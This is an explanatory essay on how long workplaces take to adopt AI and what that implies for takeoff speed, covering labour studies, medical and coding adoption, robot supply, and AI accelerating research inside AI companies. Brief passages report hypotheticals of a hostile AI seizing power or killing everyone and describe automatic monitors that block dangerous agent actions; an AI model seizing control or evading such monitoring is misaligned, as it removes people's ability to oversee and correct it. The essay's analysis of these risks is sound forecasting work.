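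The 2025 paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations it studied. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, so employers had little saved time to turn into lower staffing or higher pay. But the records end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

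Results differ for young workers. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published an analysis of records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) cites an Anthropic study that found no clear rise in unemployment in exposed jobs but about 14% less hiring of people aged 22 to 25 than expected. Bengio and colleagues cite a British study that found firms more exposed to AI had slowed hiring, especially of junior staff.

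The Danish and American results can both be right. Humlum and Vestergaard followed people who already had jobs, so their comparison would miss graduates who were never hired. It is less certain that AI caused the American decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies ended a hiring boom around the time ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford researchers still found a decline when they compared jobs within the same firm. That rules out causes that affected all jobs in a firm equally, but not the possibility that firms in general were hiring fewer beginners.

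Interviews with companies support the idea that AI affects hiring first. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from firms that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an AI agent began checking documents against its approval rules.

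These customers are describing their use of a product to the company that sells it, so the two-thirds figure can't represent businesses in general. The document reviewers example still shows how a firm can automate most of a task without dismissing anyone. A manager there could accurately report no job losses from AI, and only payroll data would reflect the jobs the company didn't create.

### Why did coding tools spread faster than medical AI?

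AI coding assistants came into wide use among software developers within one to four years of release, according to Bengio and colleagues. Medical AI systems that matched human accuracy in research often needed three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training for doctors. The first period starts at product release and the second at a research result, but the tools also had to meet very different conditions before people would use them.

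GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, went on general sale in June 2022. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by the website Stack Overflow in which 56% of professional developers reported using it. That figure is probably too high for developers as a whole, because only about 44% of respondents to the same survey said they used any AI tools in their work. It appears to cover only those who answered a question about which tools they used. Adoption was still fast for a product one year old.

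Developers had to change very little to use Copilot because they were already used to software that completed their code. Microsoft introduced a tool that completed names in code in 1997, and such tools were common among Java programmers by 2006. Copilot's suggestions were longer. Developers also did not need the tools to be reliable, since they could ignore a bad suggestion and lose only a few seconds. The leading models solved fewer than 5% of the problems in a benchmark of real software problems when it was introduced in 2023, and did not reach nearly 80% until early 2026.

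Checking takes more work when AI writes whole programs. Some of the developers interviewed by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found it quicker to write complex code themselves than to check and fix what the AI had produced. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even there, non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote. In the interview study, one company subject to safety rules required two people to review code. Safety rules also held back an experiment with agents that assess risks, because the agents were too unpredictable to meet the requirement for documented limits on a tool's behavior.

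Breast screening shows how long it can take to test a medical AI system. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In a trial of about 106,000 women, AI gave each image a risk score. One radiologist then read the lower-scoring images, using the AI's marks as a guide, and two read those with the highest scores. In early results, radiologists made 44% fewer readings, or about 112 per 100 women instead of 200. AI replaced many second readings, but a radiologist still looked at every woman's images.

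Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and gave no more false alarms. Doctors diagnosed cancer between screenings in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a 12% reduction that was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that one radiologist with AI is no worse than two without it. The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it can't show how well that would work.

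The researchers began enrolling women in April 2021 and had to follow them for two years after screening to count the cancers that radiologists had missed. A programmer, by contrast, can often find out in seconds whether code works. The trial also had to be large because missed cancers are rare, much as Waymo needed millions of miles to measure rare crashes. A new version of the AI might need to be tested again, although the hospital would not necessarily need another trial as large.

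Earlier software for reading mammograms spread with much weaker evidence. American regulators approved it in 1998, and its use grew after Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying for it in 2001. Large studies later found that it had not made diagnosis more accurate. Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026) use this case in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* to illustrate how payment affects doctors' acceptance of different kinds of AI.

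In their model, doctors profit from each reading. Suppose the profit is $20 and an AI assistant saves the practice $10 of work. The practice gains $10 as long as a doctor still signs the report. If the AI becomes good enough to work alone and insurers stop paying for the doctor's reading, the practice still saves $10 but loses the $20 profit, leaving it $10 worse off than without AI. Doctors paid this way would support AI while it assists them and oppose it once it can replace their reading, so a better system could meet more resistance.

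Fooken and colleagues offer a theory and do not claim to know anyone's motives. American radiologists' organisations did support assistive AI and oppose unsupervised AI in 2020, but they argued that AI's performance could vary between hospitals, which is a sound reason for caution. Liability law gives doctors another reason, because it tends to protect those who follow the usual standard of care more than those who follow an AI's advice. A hospital that drops human review before others do therefore takes on extra legal risk. By contrast, a programmer who accepts a bad AI suggestion usually answers only to an employer.

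Medicine can still automate a whole task when these obstacles are small. Medicare pays for an AI system that examines images of the eye for damage from diabetes and issues a report without a doctor's review. Many of the patients it could reach would otherwise get no eye examination, so the system need not take much income from specialists and can still be useful even if it is imperfect.

Health care is slow to use AI for some tasks, but not all. In early October 2026, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, according to Kent Applied. These figures count a doctor's office as an AI user if it drafts letters with a chatbot, even if a doctor still makes every diagnosis.

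## How long should the lag be for today's AI?

People who agree about what AI can do may still disagree by decades about when most workplaces will rely on it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their best-known critics, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and then to overcome most of the obstacles to adoption. The evidence on reliability, installation and spread points to lags that vary widely by kind of work, from at most about 3 years for research inside AI companies to at least 13 years for physical work in plants.

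### Why the lag could last decades

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages. Invention and innovation come first, followed by two stages of diffusion, in which people learn to use a product and organisations and laws change to suit it. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in AI methods speeds up only invention. The early stages depend on the later ones, because developers discover many faults only when people use a product. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

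Chess and driving show how much the need for real-world practice matters. AlphaZero played chess against itself and within a few hours was better than any person. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because they had to learn partly on real roads and developers could add cars only as fast as safety allowed. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a magazine debate between Cotra and Narayanan, discusses two sources of this delay. Developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects while a system still has faults.

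The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after 10 or 20 hours, so future AI might also learn from far less data. This somewhat understates how much experience human drivers rely on, since a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how people and objects move. Even an AI that learned quickly would also need a long record on real roads to prove its safety.

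AI's progress on work that a computer can't check would help settle this dispute. Developers train models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and Newsroom America notes that this is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. If later models close that gap without years of practice in real workplaces, the need to learn through use is a weak limit on the pace of automation.

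Employees also know many things that nobody has written down, such as which customers will accept a late delivery. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to learn such details separately in each industry and sometimes in each organisation, partly because firms don't want to share sensitive data. In *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman describes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's reply that a company could train an AI worker once and make a million copies, with all its unwritten knowledge intact. This would help most within one large company, because a copy that knows how one insurer handles claims would still have to learn how the next one does it.

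We could measure this by comparing the staff time needed to set up the same AI system for its first customer and its hundredth. Suppliers still send people to do this setup. OpenAI, for example, has engineers who work inside customers' businesses, including the tractor maker John Deere, to fit its models to each customer's work.

Mistakes with serious consequences give firms another reason to go slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Epic, a medical records company, built a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether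 a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the illness.

The AI Futures Project argues that examples like this describe the most cautious users, while the boldest determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without a formal decision by a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with an American Medical Association survey, in which most doctors used AI but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

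Both figures are now old, and they come from questions too different to compare directly. More importantly, a doctor who asks a chatbot for advice still makes the decision. Bold users can therefore shorten the lag to adoption by years without shortening the lag to automation much. To settle whether the lag to automation has shortened, we would need to know how many medical or legal decisions are made without professional review, and whether insurers are willing to cover them.

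Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend some of the delay they predict. They want people to keep control of AI systems and expect regulation and market pressure to support this. Newman concludes that their case depends largely on the prediction that AI won't soon become far more general than past technologies, and on people choosing not to give up supervision for speed. If firms and governments choose differently, the lag could be shorter even if the rest of the argument is right.

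### Why the lag could be much shorter

Software doesn't need factories to spread. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80% of students at one elite American college were using AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. Cost was not an obstacle, and the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) notes that people can use AI by typing or speaking, without special training.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can have access to AI without using it much. Many American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

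That second example also supports the other side. When OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that chose the model automatically, use of thinking models rose dramatically. A better product removed a delay that might have looked like slowly changing habits. Students are also an unusually easy case, since they have no billing system to rebuild and no staff to lay off. Hours of use and the number of tasks handed over completely would be more informative than user counts.

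General models also reduce custom work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that language models have made it fairly trivial to build a translation program, but they wrote in 2025 that most products still needed a lot of hand-written code. A social network, for example, might have as many as a million lines around the model that recommends posts. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, replies that some companies now write little code by hand, and that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code.

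The critique is right that the cost of writing code is now a much smaller obstacle, but a small firm may still not save enough to justify the project. The bakery that had to employ about 220 bakers for a vision system to pay for itself would still need about 22 if AI cut the engineering and maintenance costs by 90%.

A more ambitious claim is that AI will speed its own adoption by doing the integration itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes a version of it to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. On this view, very capable AI could adapt to an organisation, learn on the job and fix problems with its own installation, much as a new employee settles in without the firm redesigning its offices.

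How much AI agents can shorten the lag depends on what takes up the time. Suppose an insurer needs 12 months to introduce an AI system, half for engineering and half for contracts, staff training and legal approval. If AI agents do the engineering ten times as fast, the project takes 6.6 months, and even instant engineering would only reduce that to 6.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that part of the lag will remain because a better technical design can't remove limits outside the AI system, such as the law. The AI Futures Project answers that superintelligent AI could influence officials to reduce bureaucracy, but nobody can test this yet. Kapoor and colleagues accept that clinical trials, which take years, can hold back drugs that AI helps to discover, and they want to study whether regulators could make testing faster. The simplest way to test the wider claim would be to measure how long similar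 firms take to go from signing a contract to routine use with each new generation of models. If engineering time falls but the total barely changes, outside limits are determining the length of the lag.

Slow firms may also lose their customers to new firms. Newman suggests that start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules could adopt AI early and outcompete everyone else. A new firm avoids much of the productivity dip that comes with reorganising.

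New AI-based firms would also take time to displace older ones. Suppose they have 1% of an industry's sales, and the ratio of their sales to the older firms' sales doubles every year. They would pass half of the market after about 6.6 years (ln(99)/ln(2)). If the ratio grew by 50% a year, they would need more than 11 years. Regulation can slow them further, since a start-up law firm still needs licensed lawyers. Less cautious firms don't always win. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo was more cautious than Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit and outlasted both. The market share of firms founded since 2022 would show whether newcomers are displacing established firms or mostly selling tools to them.

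### What happens inside AI companies?

AI companies face few of these obstacles. Their staff know the models well, and the companies can use them for most research without a regulator's permission, starting before the models are released to the public. The AI Futures Project's argument depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, so slow adoption by hospitals would not refute it.

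METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some direct evidence from one company. A small team examined internal performance data, computing and staffing records, and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though this estimate is tentative.

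The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, if AI has measurably sped up a company's research, its staff must already use it routinely for some of that work. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has probably crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

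Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Their critics also make concessions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about slow diffusion, and the AI Futures Project accepts that AI faces more barriers where firms have to build robots and refit factories. Much of the apparent contradiction disappears when the lag is estimated separately for each kind of work.

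### An estimate in three parts

This estimate is inferred from several kinds of evidence and is not a published finding. The lag runs from when AI first succeeds at a task in about half of its attempts to when half of the workplaces that could use it for that task do so routinely, without a person redoing or checking every result. A credible demonstration in the strict sense comes later than this starting point, because it requires the reliability that a workplace needs. Starting the lag there would leave out the wait for reliability.

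| Kind of work | Wait for reliability | Installation and reorganisation | Spread to half of workplaces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research inside AI companies | 0–1 years | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–3 |
| Software work elsewhere | 0.5–3 | 0.5–2 | 1–8 | 1–13 |
| Office work with legal liability | 2–6 | 3–5 | 4–15 | 5–26 |
| Physical work in plants | 5–9 | 0–5 | 8–37 | 13–51 |

For the three kinds of computer work, the estimated waits for reliability assume that time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured. AI researchers can often test a result automatically and retry, so they may not need to wait at all. Their high value is the 10 months needed to go from 50% to 80% reliability if the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For other software work, the low value is the 6 months needed to reach 80% if the failure rate is constant, and the high value is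 the 37 months needed to reach 99% if it falls.

For work with legal liability, the low value is 22 months, the shorter of the two waits for 99% reliability. The high value is 75 months: 57 to reach 99.9% reliability, plus 18 for the gap between benchmarks and real work. METR's horizons don't cover robots, so the values for physical work are based on how long earlier machines took to go from demonstration to deployment. Five years passed between the first ride by a lone passenger in a Google car and Waymo's public service, and nine between the Delft picking robot and Amazon's Vulcan.

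Evidence on installation is thinner. The values for AI companies are assumed from how few obstacles they face. For software work elsewhere, the six-month value is the length of the forecasting project that Svanberg's team used to estimate engineering costs, and the two-year value is a guess. For work with legal liability, the range is three to five years, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for medical AI. For physical work, the range runs from days, because a ready-made robot cell can start that quickly, to five years, which is how long robots took to raise productivity in Brazil.

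For software work, the low value for the spread across firms is one year, the fastest that coding assistants came into wide use. Those assistants leave the programmer in charge, so the high value is about 8 years, the average for Mansfield's twelve industrial innovations. For work with legal liability, the low value is a little over 4 years. AI use is spreading among American businesses with b at about 0.5, and at that speed it takes 2.197/0.5 years to go from 10% to 50%. The high value is 15 years, the time taken by the slowest of Mansfield's twelve innovations.

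For physical work, the low value of 8 years comes from major Japanese firms, and the high value comes from the much slower spread among German plants. With b at 0.125, going from 1% to 50% takes 4.595/0.125, or about 37 years. The lag of at most one year for AI companies is also an assumption, based on how few of them there are and how closely they watch each other.

### Where do the parts overlap?

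The high totals add all three parts, as if each began only after the previous one ended. The low totals allow for overlap, which differs between kinds of work. A software firm can install an AI agent that still makes many mistakes, have programmers check the results, and drop the checks later. Other firms can do the same at the same time, so the shortest total is the length of the longest part, one year.

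Legal liability allows less overlap because a regulator or insurer will probably want evidence of reliability before accepting unchecked work. The first two parts therefore run one after the other and take at least 2 + 3 = 5 years, though firms can begin adopting the system with human checks during that time. For physical work, the wait for reliability comes before most of the spread, since few firms will buy a robot that keeps dropping parts. The minimum there is 5 + 8 = 13 years.

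Some of the high totals count the same delay twice. The three to five years for medicine run until use is widespread, so they already include some of the spread across hospitals. Brazil's five years include time when car plants were still adding robots. The highest totals also require every part to be slow. But an AI system that learned quickly on the job would shorten all three parts, so the low end is more likely than if the parts varied independently.

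Faster progress in AI alone would reduce the high totals only modestly. Halving every wait for reliability would cut the longest lag for work with legal liability from 26 years to 23. Halving the time AI takes to spread across firms would cut it to 18.5. The dispute between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics is therefore mostly about whether better AI can also speed up installation and spread.

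The table's totals can be converted into dates for a particular task. Public models could complete half of METR's one-hour software tasks by March 2025. Of the software firms that could leave tasks of that length to AI, half would then be doing so by some date between 2026 and 2038. Current surveys can't show how close firms are to that share. The totals don't cover tasks that AI still fails more than half the time. Automating every task in a job may take much longer.

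### Could factories make enough robots?

Robot supply hardly limits the first half of adoption. The United States has about 289,000 manufacturing plants. If half of them each needed two robots, the median among German users, they would need 289,000 robots. Factories worldwide installed more than twice that many in 2025.

Supply matters much more if robots are to take over a large part of the world's physical work. A billion robots, roughly one for every eight people, would be 200 times the 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025. If the number of robots grows at an annual rate g, reaching a billion would take ln(200)/ln(1 + g) years.

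| Yearly growth in robots in use | Years from 5 million to 1 billion | Where that rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 61 | Robots in use worldwide, 2025 |
| 27% | 22 | Yearly installations in India, 2020–2025 |
| 47% | 14 | Robots per worker in six economies, 1970s and 1980s |
| 100% | 7.6 | Hypothetical yearly doubling |

IFR's growth rate for India is for new robots per year, but if installations grow at a steady rate for long enough, the number of robots in use grows at the same rate. India installed only about 10,500 robots in 2025, and small markets can grow quickly by importing from large ones. China is a better guide to what a large robot industry can do. Its installations grew by 20% in 2025, and at that rate the world would need 29 years.

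Doubling the number of robots in use every year would be much harder than the formula suggests. In the first year, factories would have to make more than 5 million robots, over eight times as many as they installed in 2025. In the seventh year, they would have to make 320 million, more than three times the number of cars and trucks the world produces in a year. If yearly *production* doubled instead, starting from 600,000, the total would take just under ten years to reach a billion, even if no robot wore out.

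There is no agreed maximum for how fast an industry can grow, so past expansions are the main guide. The growth of American aircraft production in the Second World War is one of the fastest on record. Output rose from about 6,000 planes in 1940 to about 48,000 in 1942, faster than doubling every year, and doubled again to about 96,000 by 1944. The government paid for new factories and guaranteed sales, and carmakers converted existing plants and moved trained workers to the new product.

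Given that record, robot production could plausibly double each year for a few years if governments or investors treat it as equally urgent. Car factories could probably switch to making robots, as they once switched to aircraft. But eight doublings in a row would soon exhaust the plants available for conversion, and the makers of motors, gears and bearings would have to expand just as quickly. Robots that build robots could ease the shortage of factory workers, but production would still need new mines and power connections.

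IFR forecasts that installations in 2029 will be only about a third above those in 2025. The forecast reflects demand as well as supply, and most factories that want a robot today can buy one. If robots suddenly became more capable, demand would rise long before the industry had the capacity to meet it.

Installation would need to grow at the same pace. If each new robot took only 10 hours of an engineer's time, installing 320 million in a year would take 3.2 billion hours, or the full-time work of 1.6 million engineers.

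## Does slow deployment make takeoff slower?

Slow deployment delays AI's effect on the economy, but it has much less influence on how fast AI improves. AI companies use their newest models in their own research almost immediately, and that research helps determine what the next models can do. A long lag in other workplaces could make the economic change more sudden once it begins.

### Takeoff in capability and in output

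Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, notes that people rarely make clear what would count as a completed takeoff.

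Some people measure takeoff by AI capability, for example by counting the years between AI that can do a fifth of all office tasks and AI that can do all of them. Others measure it by the world's economic output.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the best-known output test in 2018. Under his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At roughly the recent growth rate of 3% a year, output takes 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires 19% growth a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

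The table applies the test to two invented economies.

| | Growth in the four years before | Total growth over those years | Growth in year five | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early effects | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 140% | 100% | Slow |
| Late effects | 3%, 3%, 5%, 10% | 23% | 100% | Fast |

The second economy has a fast takeoff because AI had added so little to output before year five. A long deployment lag could produce this pattern by limiting AI's effect on output until AI is very powerful.

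### Which premise carries the argument?

The argument that slow deployment means slow takeoff has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most workplaces take years to start using AI for a task after it can do the task.
2. AI's effect on output depends on how widely workplaces use it.
3. AI progress depends on wide deployment.
4. Therefore, takeoff will be slow in both capability and output.

The evidence on robots, telephones and office software supports the claim that most workplaces take years to adopt new technology. AI also seems unlikely to transform output if few workplaces use it. But slow adoption would limit how fast AI companies can improve their models only if that progress depends on wide deployment, as the argument assumes. If it doesn't, AI could overtake the best human experts before most hospitals have finished negotiating contracts for an earlier version.

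So far, AI capability has grown much faster than adoption. The share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in less than eleven months. Kinniment and colleagues measured a doubling time of 3.6 months for AI time horizons, which would mean about eightfold growth over the same period.

Even when takeoff is measured by output, a long lag makes it later but not necessarily slower. Suppose AI can do 20% of the world's work in 2028 and all of it in 2034, so capability takeoff lasts six years. The table shows when workplaces would have automated those same shares of work.

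| Lag for the first 20% | Lag for the last tasks | Workplaces reach both points | Length of output takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 years | 2038 and 2044 | 6 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2038 and 2039 | 1 year |
| 5 years | 15 years | 2033 and 2049 | 16 years |

A constant lag of ten years delays the whole takeoff by ten years without changing its length. If the lag shrinks as AI improves, for example because AI systems learn to install themselves, output takes off faster than capability did. If the last tasks to be automated have the longest lags, output takes off more slowly. This last case is plausible because physical work has the longest lag in the earlier estimates and may also be the last work AI learns to do.

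### What did forecasters expect?

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano traced most of the disagreement about takeoff speed to what happens before anyone builds an AI powerful enough to transform the world by itself. He expected weaker AI to have large economic effects well before then, and to have radically changed the world by the time such a system existed. A slightly worse version of any powerful AI should exist a little earlier, and companies would have strong reasons to sell it.

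Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed with Christiano in a long written debate in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarised the debate the following year. Yudkowsky thought the economy might keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, with no period of explosive growth first.

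Yudkowsky thought regulation and other friction could keep AI from having much effect on output. An AI might design a much cheaper house, for instance, but the builder would still need a permit. He also doubted that investors would anticipate what was coming and so make the change more gradual. Even stock markets, which exist partly to anticipate such events, had reacted late to Covid.

Events since then support parts of both views. AI has become a large business through a series of steadily better products, much as Christiano expected. But although AI can now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for more than a century, world output has not accelerated noticeably, and few businesses report that AI has changed how many people they employ. That gap between capability and output is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

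Takeoff could still be slow or fast by Christiano's test, but if transformative AI arrives soon, little time remains for a slow one. If output first doubles within a single year in 2031, a slow takeoff would require output to double over a four-year period starting no later than 2027, with growth averaging 19% a year. Deployment is currently far too slow for that. Anyone who expects both long deployment lags and an AI-driven economic explosion around 2031 should therefore expect a *fast* takeoff by Christiano's definition.

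Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, argued in the 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that world output is an overrated measure of AI progress. Kokotajlo thought the most important date was the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to change how AI turns out. This could come well before or well after growth accelerates, and Kokotajlo thought it would probably come before.

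Large differences in AI capability can also lead to small differences in output. Suppose people always buy two goods in fixed amounts and spend $50 on each. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper to produce, the pair costs $55 instead of $100, so the economy can produce about 1.8 times as many pairs. If AI makes that good 10,000 times cheaper, the economy can still produce only about twice as many pairs as it did before AI. The second AI is far more capable, but most of the remaining cost comes from the good it can't make more cheaply.

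Measurement has since moved in the direction Kokotajlo wanted. In 2026, Anthropic and METR both published estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. That speedup can rise for years before economic growth figures change. Economic output is still the better measure for questions about wages or living standards.

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a mathematical model of takeoff in 2023. It uses "effective compute", which combines the computing used to train AI with the efficiency of the training methods. Davidson measured capability takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily do all of them. AI could "readily" do a task if using it would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation.

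The length of that period depends on how much more effective compute the second AI needs than the first, and how fast effective compute grows. Davidson's central estimate was about 10,000 times as much. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, the takeoff lasts four years. If AI help with research raises that growth to a hundredfold a year, the takeoff lasts two years. Davidson's median forecast was about three years, with a wide range on either side.

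The capability measure leaves out most deployment delays, and Davidson warned that the model's measures of economic impact also left out some. Davidson thought economic impact was probably the more important question but harder to forecast. In an extreme case, regulation could keep AI from affecting output until a hostile AI seized power, so takeoff would be gradual in capability but abrupt in output.

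No agreed measurement shows whether or when AI passed Davidson's 20% mark, so nobody can check the three-year forecast yet. But evidence now supports the model's main feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research before it can do everything.

### How much of their own research do AI companies automate?

AI companies have an unusually short deployment lag, partly because they build the models they use. Their researchers can report a model's faults directly to the people who built it.

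Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code its engineers added to the company's software each day was steady from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote most of it. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

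In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a broader measure. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July records and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did. The scale runs from no AI to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of the task from a general instruction and a person only supervises.

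| AI's part in Anthropic's research and development, August 2026 | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| AI works with no human involvement | None |
| AI leads | About 26% |
| AI collaborates, leads or works alone | Over 90% |

Claude had led less than 1% of the work in February. If this share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, its speed b is at least 7 a year, about fourteen times the speed at which AI use is spreading among American businesses. The comparison is loose because the first speed is for the share of work inside one company, and the second is for the share of companies that use AI at all. Anthropic also used Claude to grade the company's own use of Claude, so an outside check would be valuable.

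Anthropic has reduced human checking as part of this arrangement. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's AI agents took more than a billion actions in August, and that an automatic monitor blocked about 0.002% of them as dangerous. Other automatic checks flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review roughly the 50 most serious. These checks look for dangerous behaviour, so they don't measure how often the agents' research is wrong.

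The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. The rise shows how quickly researchers at an AI company can increase their use of AI, but it measures spending rather than results.

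### Has this sped up AI progress?

The METR assessment described earlier is the best evidence on results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that the models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in an Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic's models made as much progress on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not explain the change.

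The finding surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI.) Part of the acceleration appears only in models that Anthropic had not released. Including the most recent of these raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

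The estimate has serious weaknesses. It covers only well-defined tasks, and the acceleration may be smaller on messier work. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from judging how strong METR's unpublished evidence is.

METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

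AI research can accelerate without full automation. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, published in May, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking this possibility. By October, Anthropic's models still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though its researchers described signs that the models soon might.

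### How much can a bottleneck slow research?

Research speeds up much less than its fastest parts if some of the work still takes as long as before. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes 90 days of a 100-day research project 100 times faster, that work takes 0.9 days. The other 10 days are work AI can't speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to run. The whole project now takes 10.9 days, so it finishes about 9 times as fast. The table shows other cases.

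| Share of work AI speeds up | That share runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Once AI does 90% of research work 100 times faster, speeding up that work further adds almost nothing, and speeding up part of the remaining 10% matters far more. Even if that 10% stayed at its old speed, research overall would go about nine times faster. That would still be an enormous gain, since it would fit nine years of earlier research into one.

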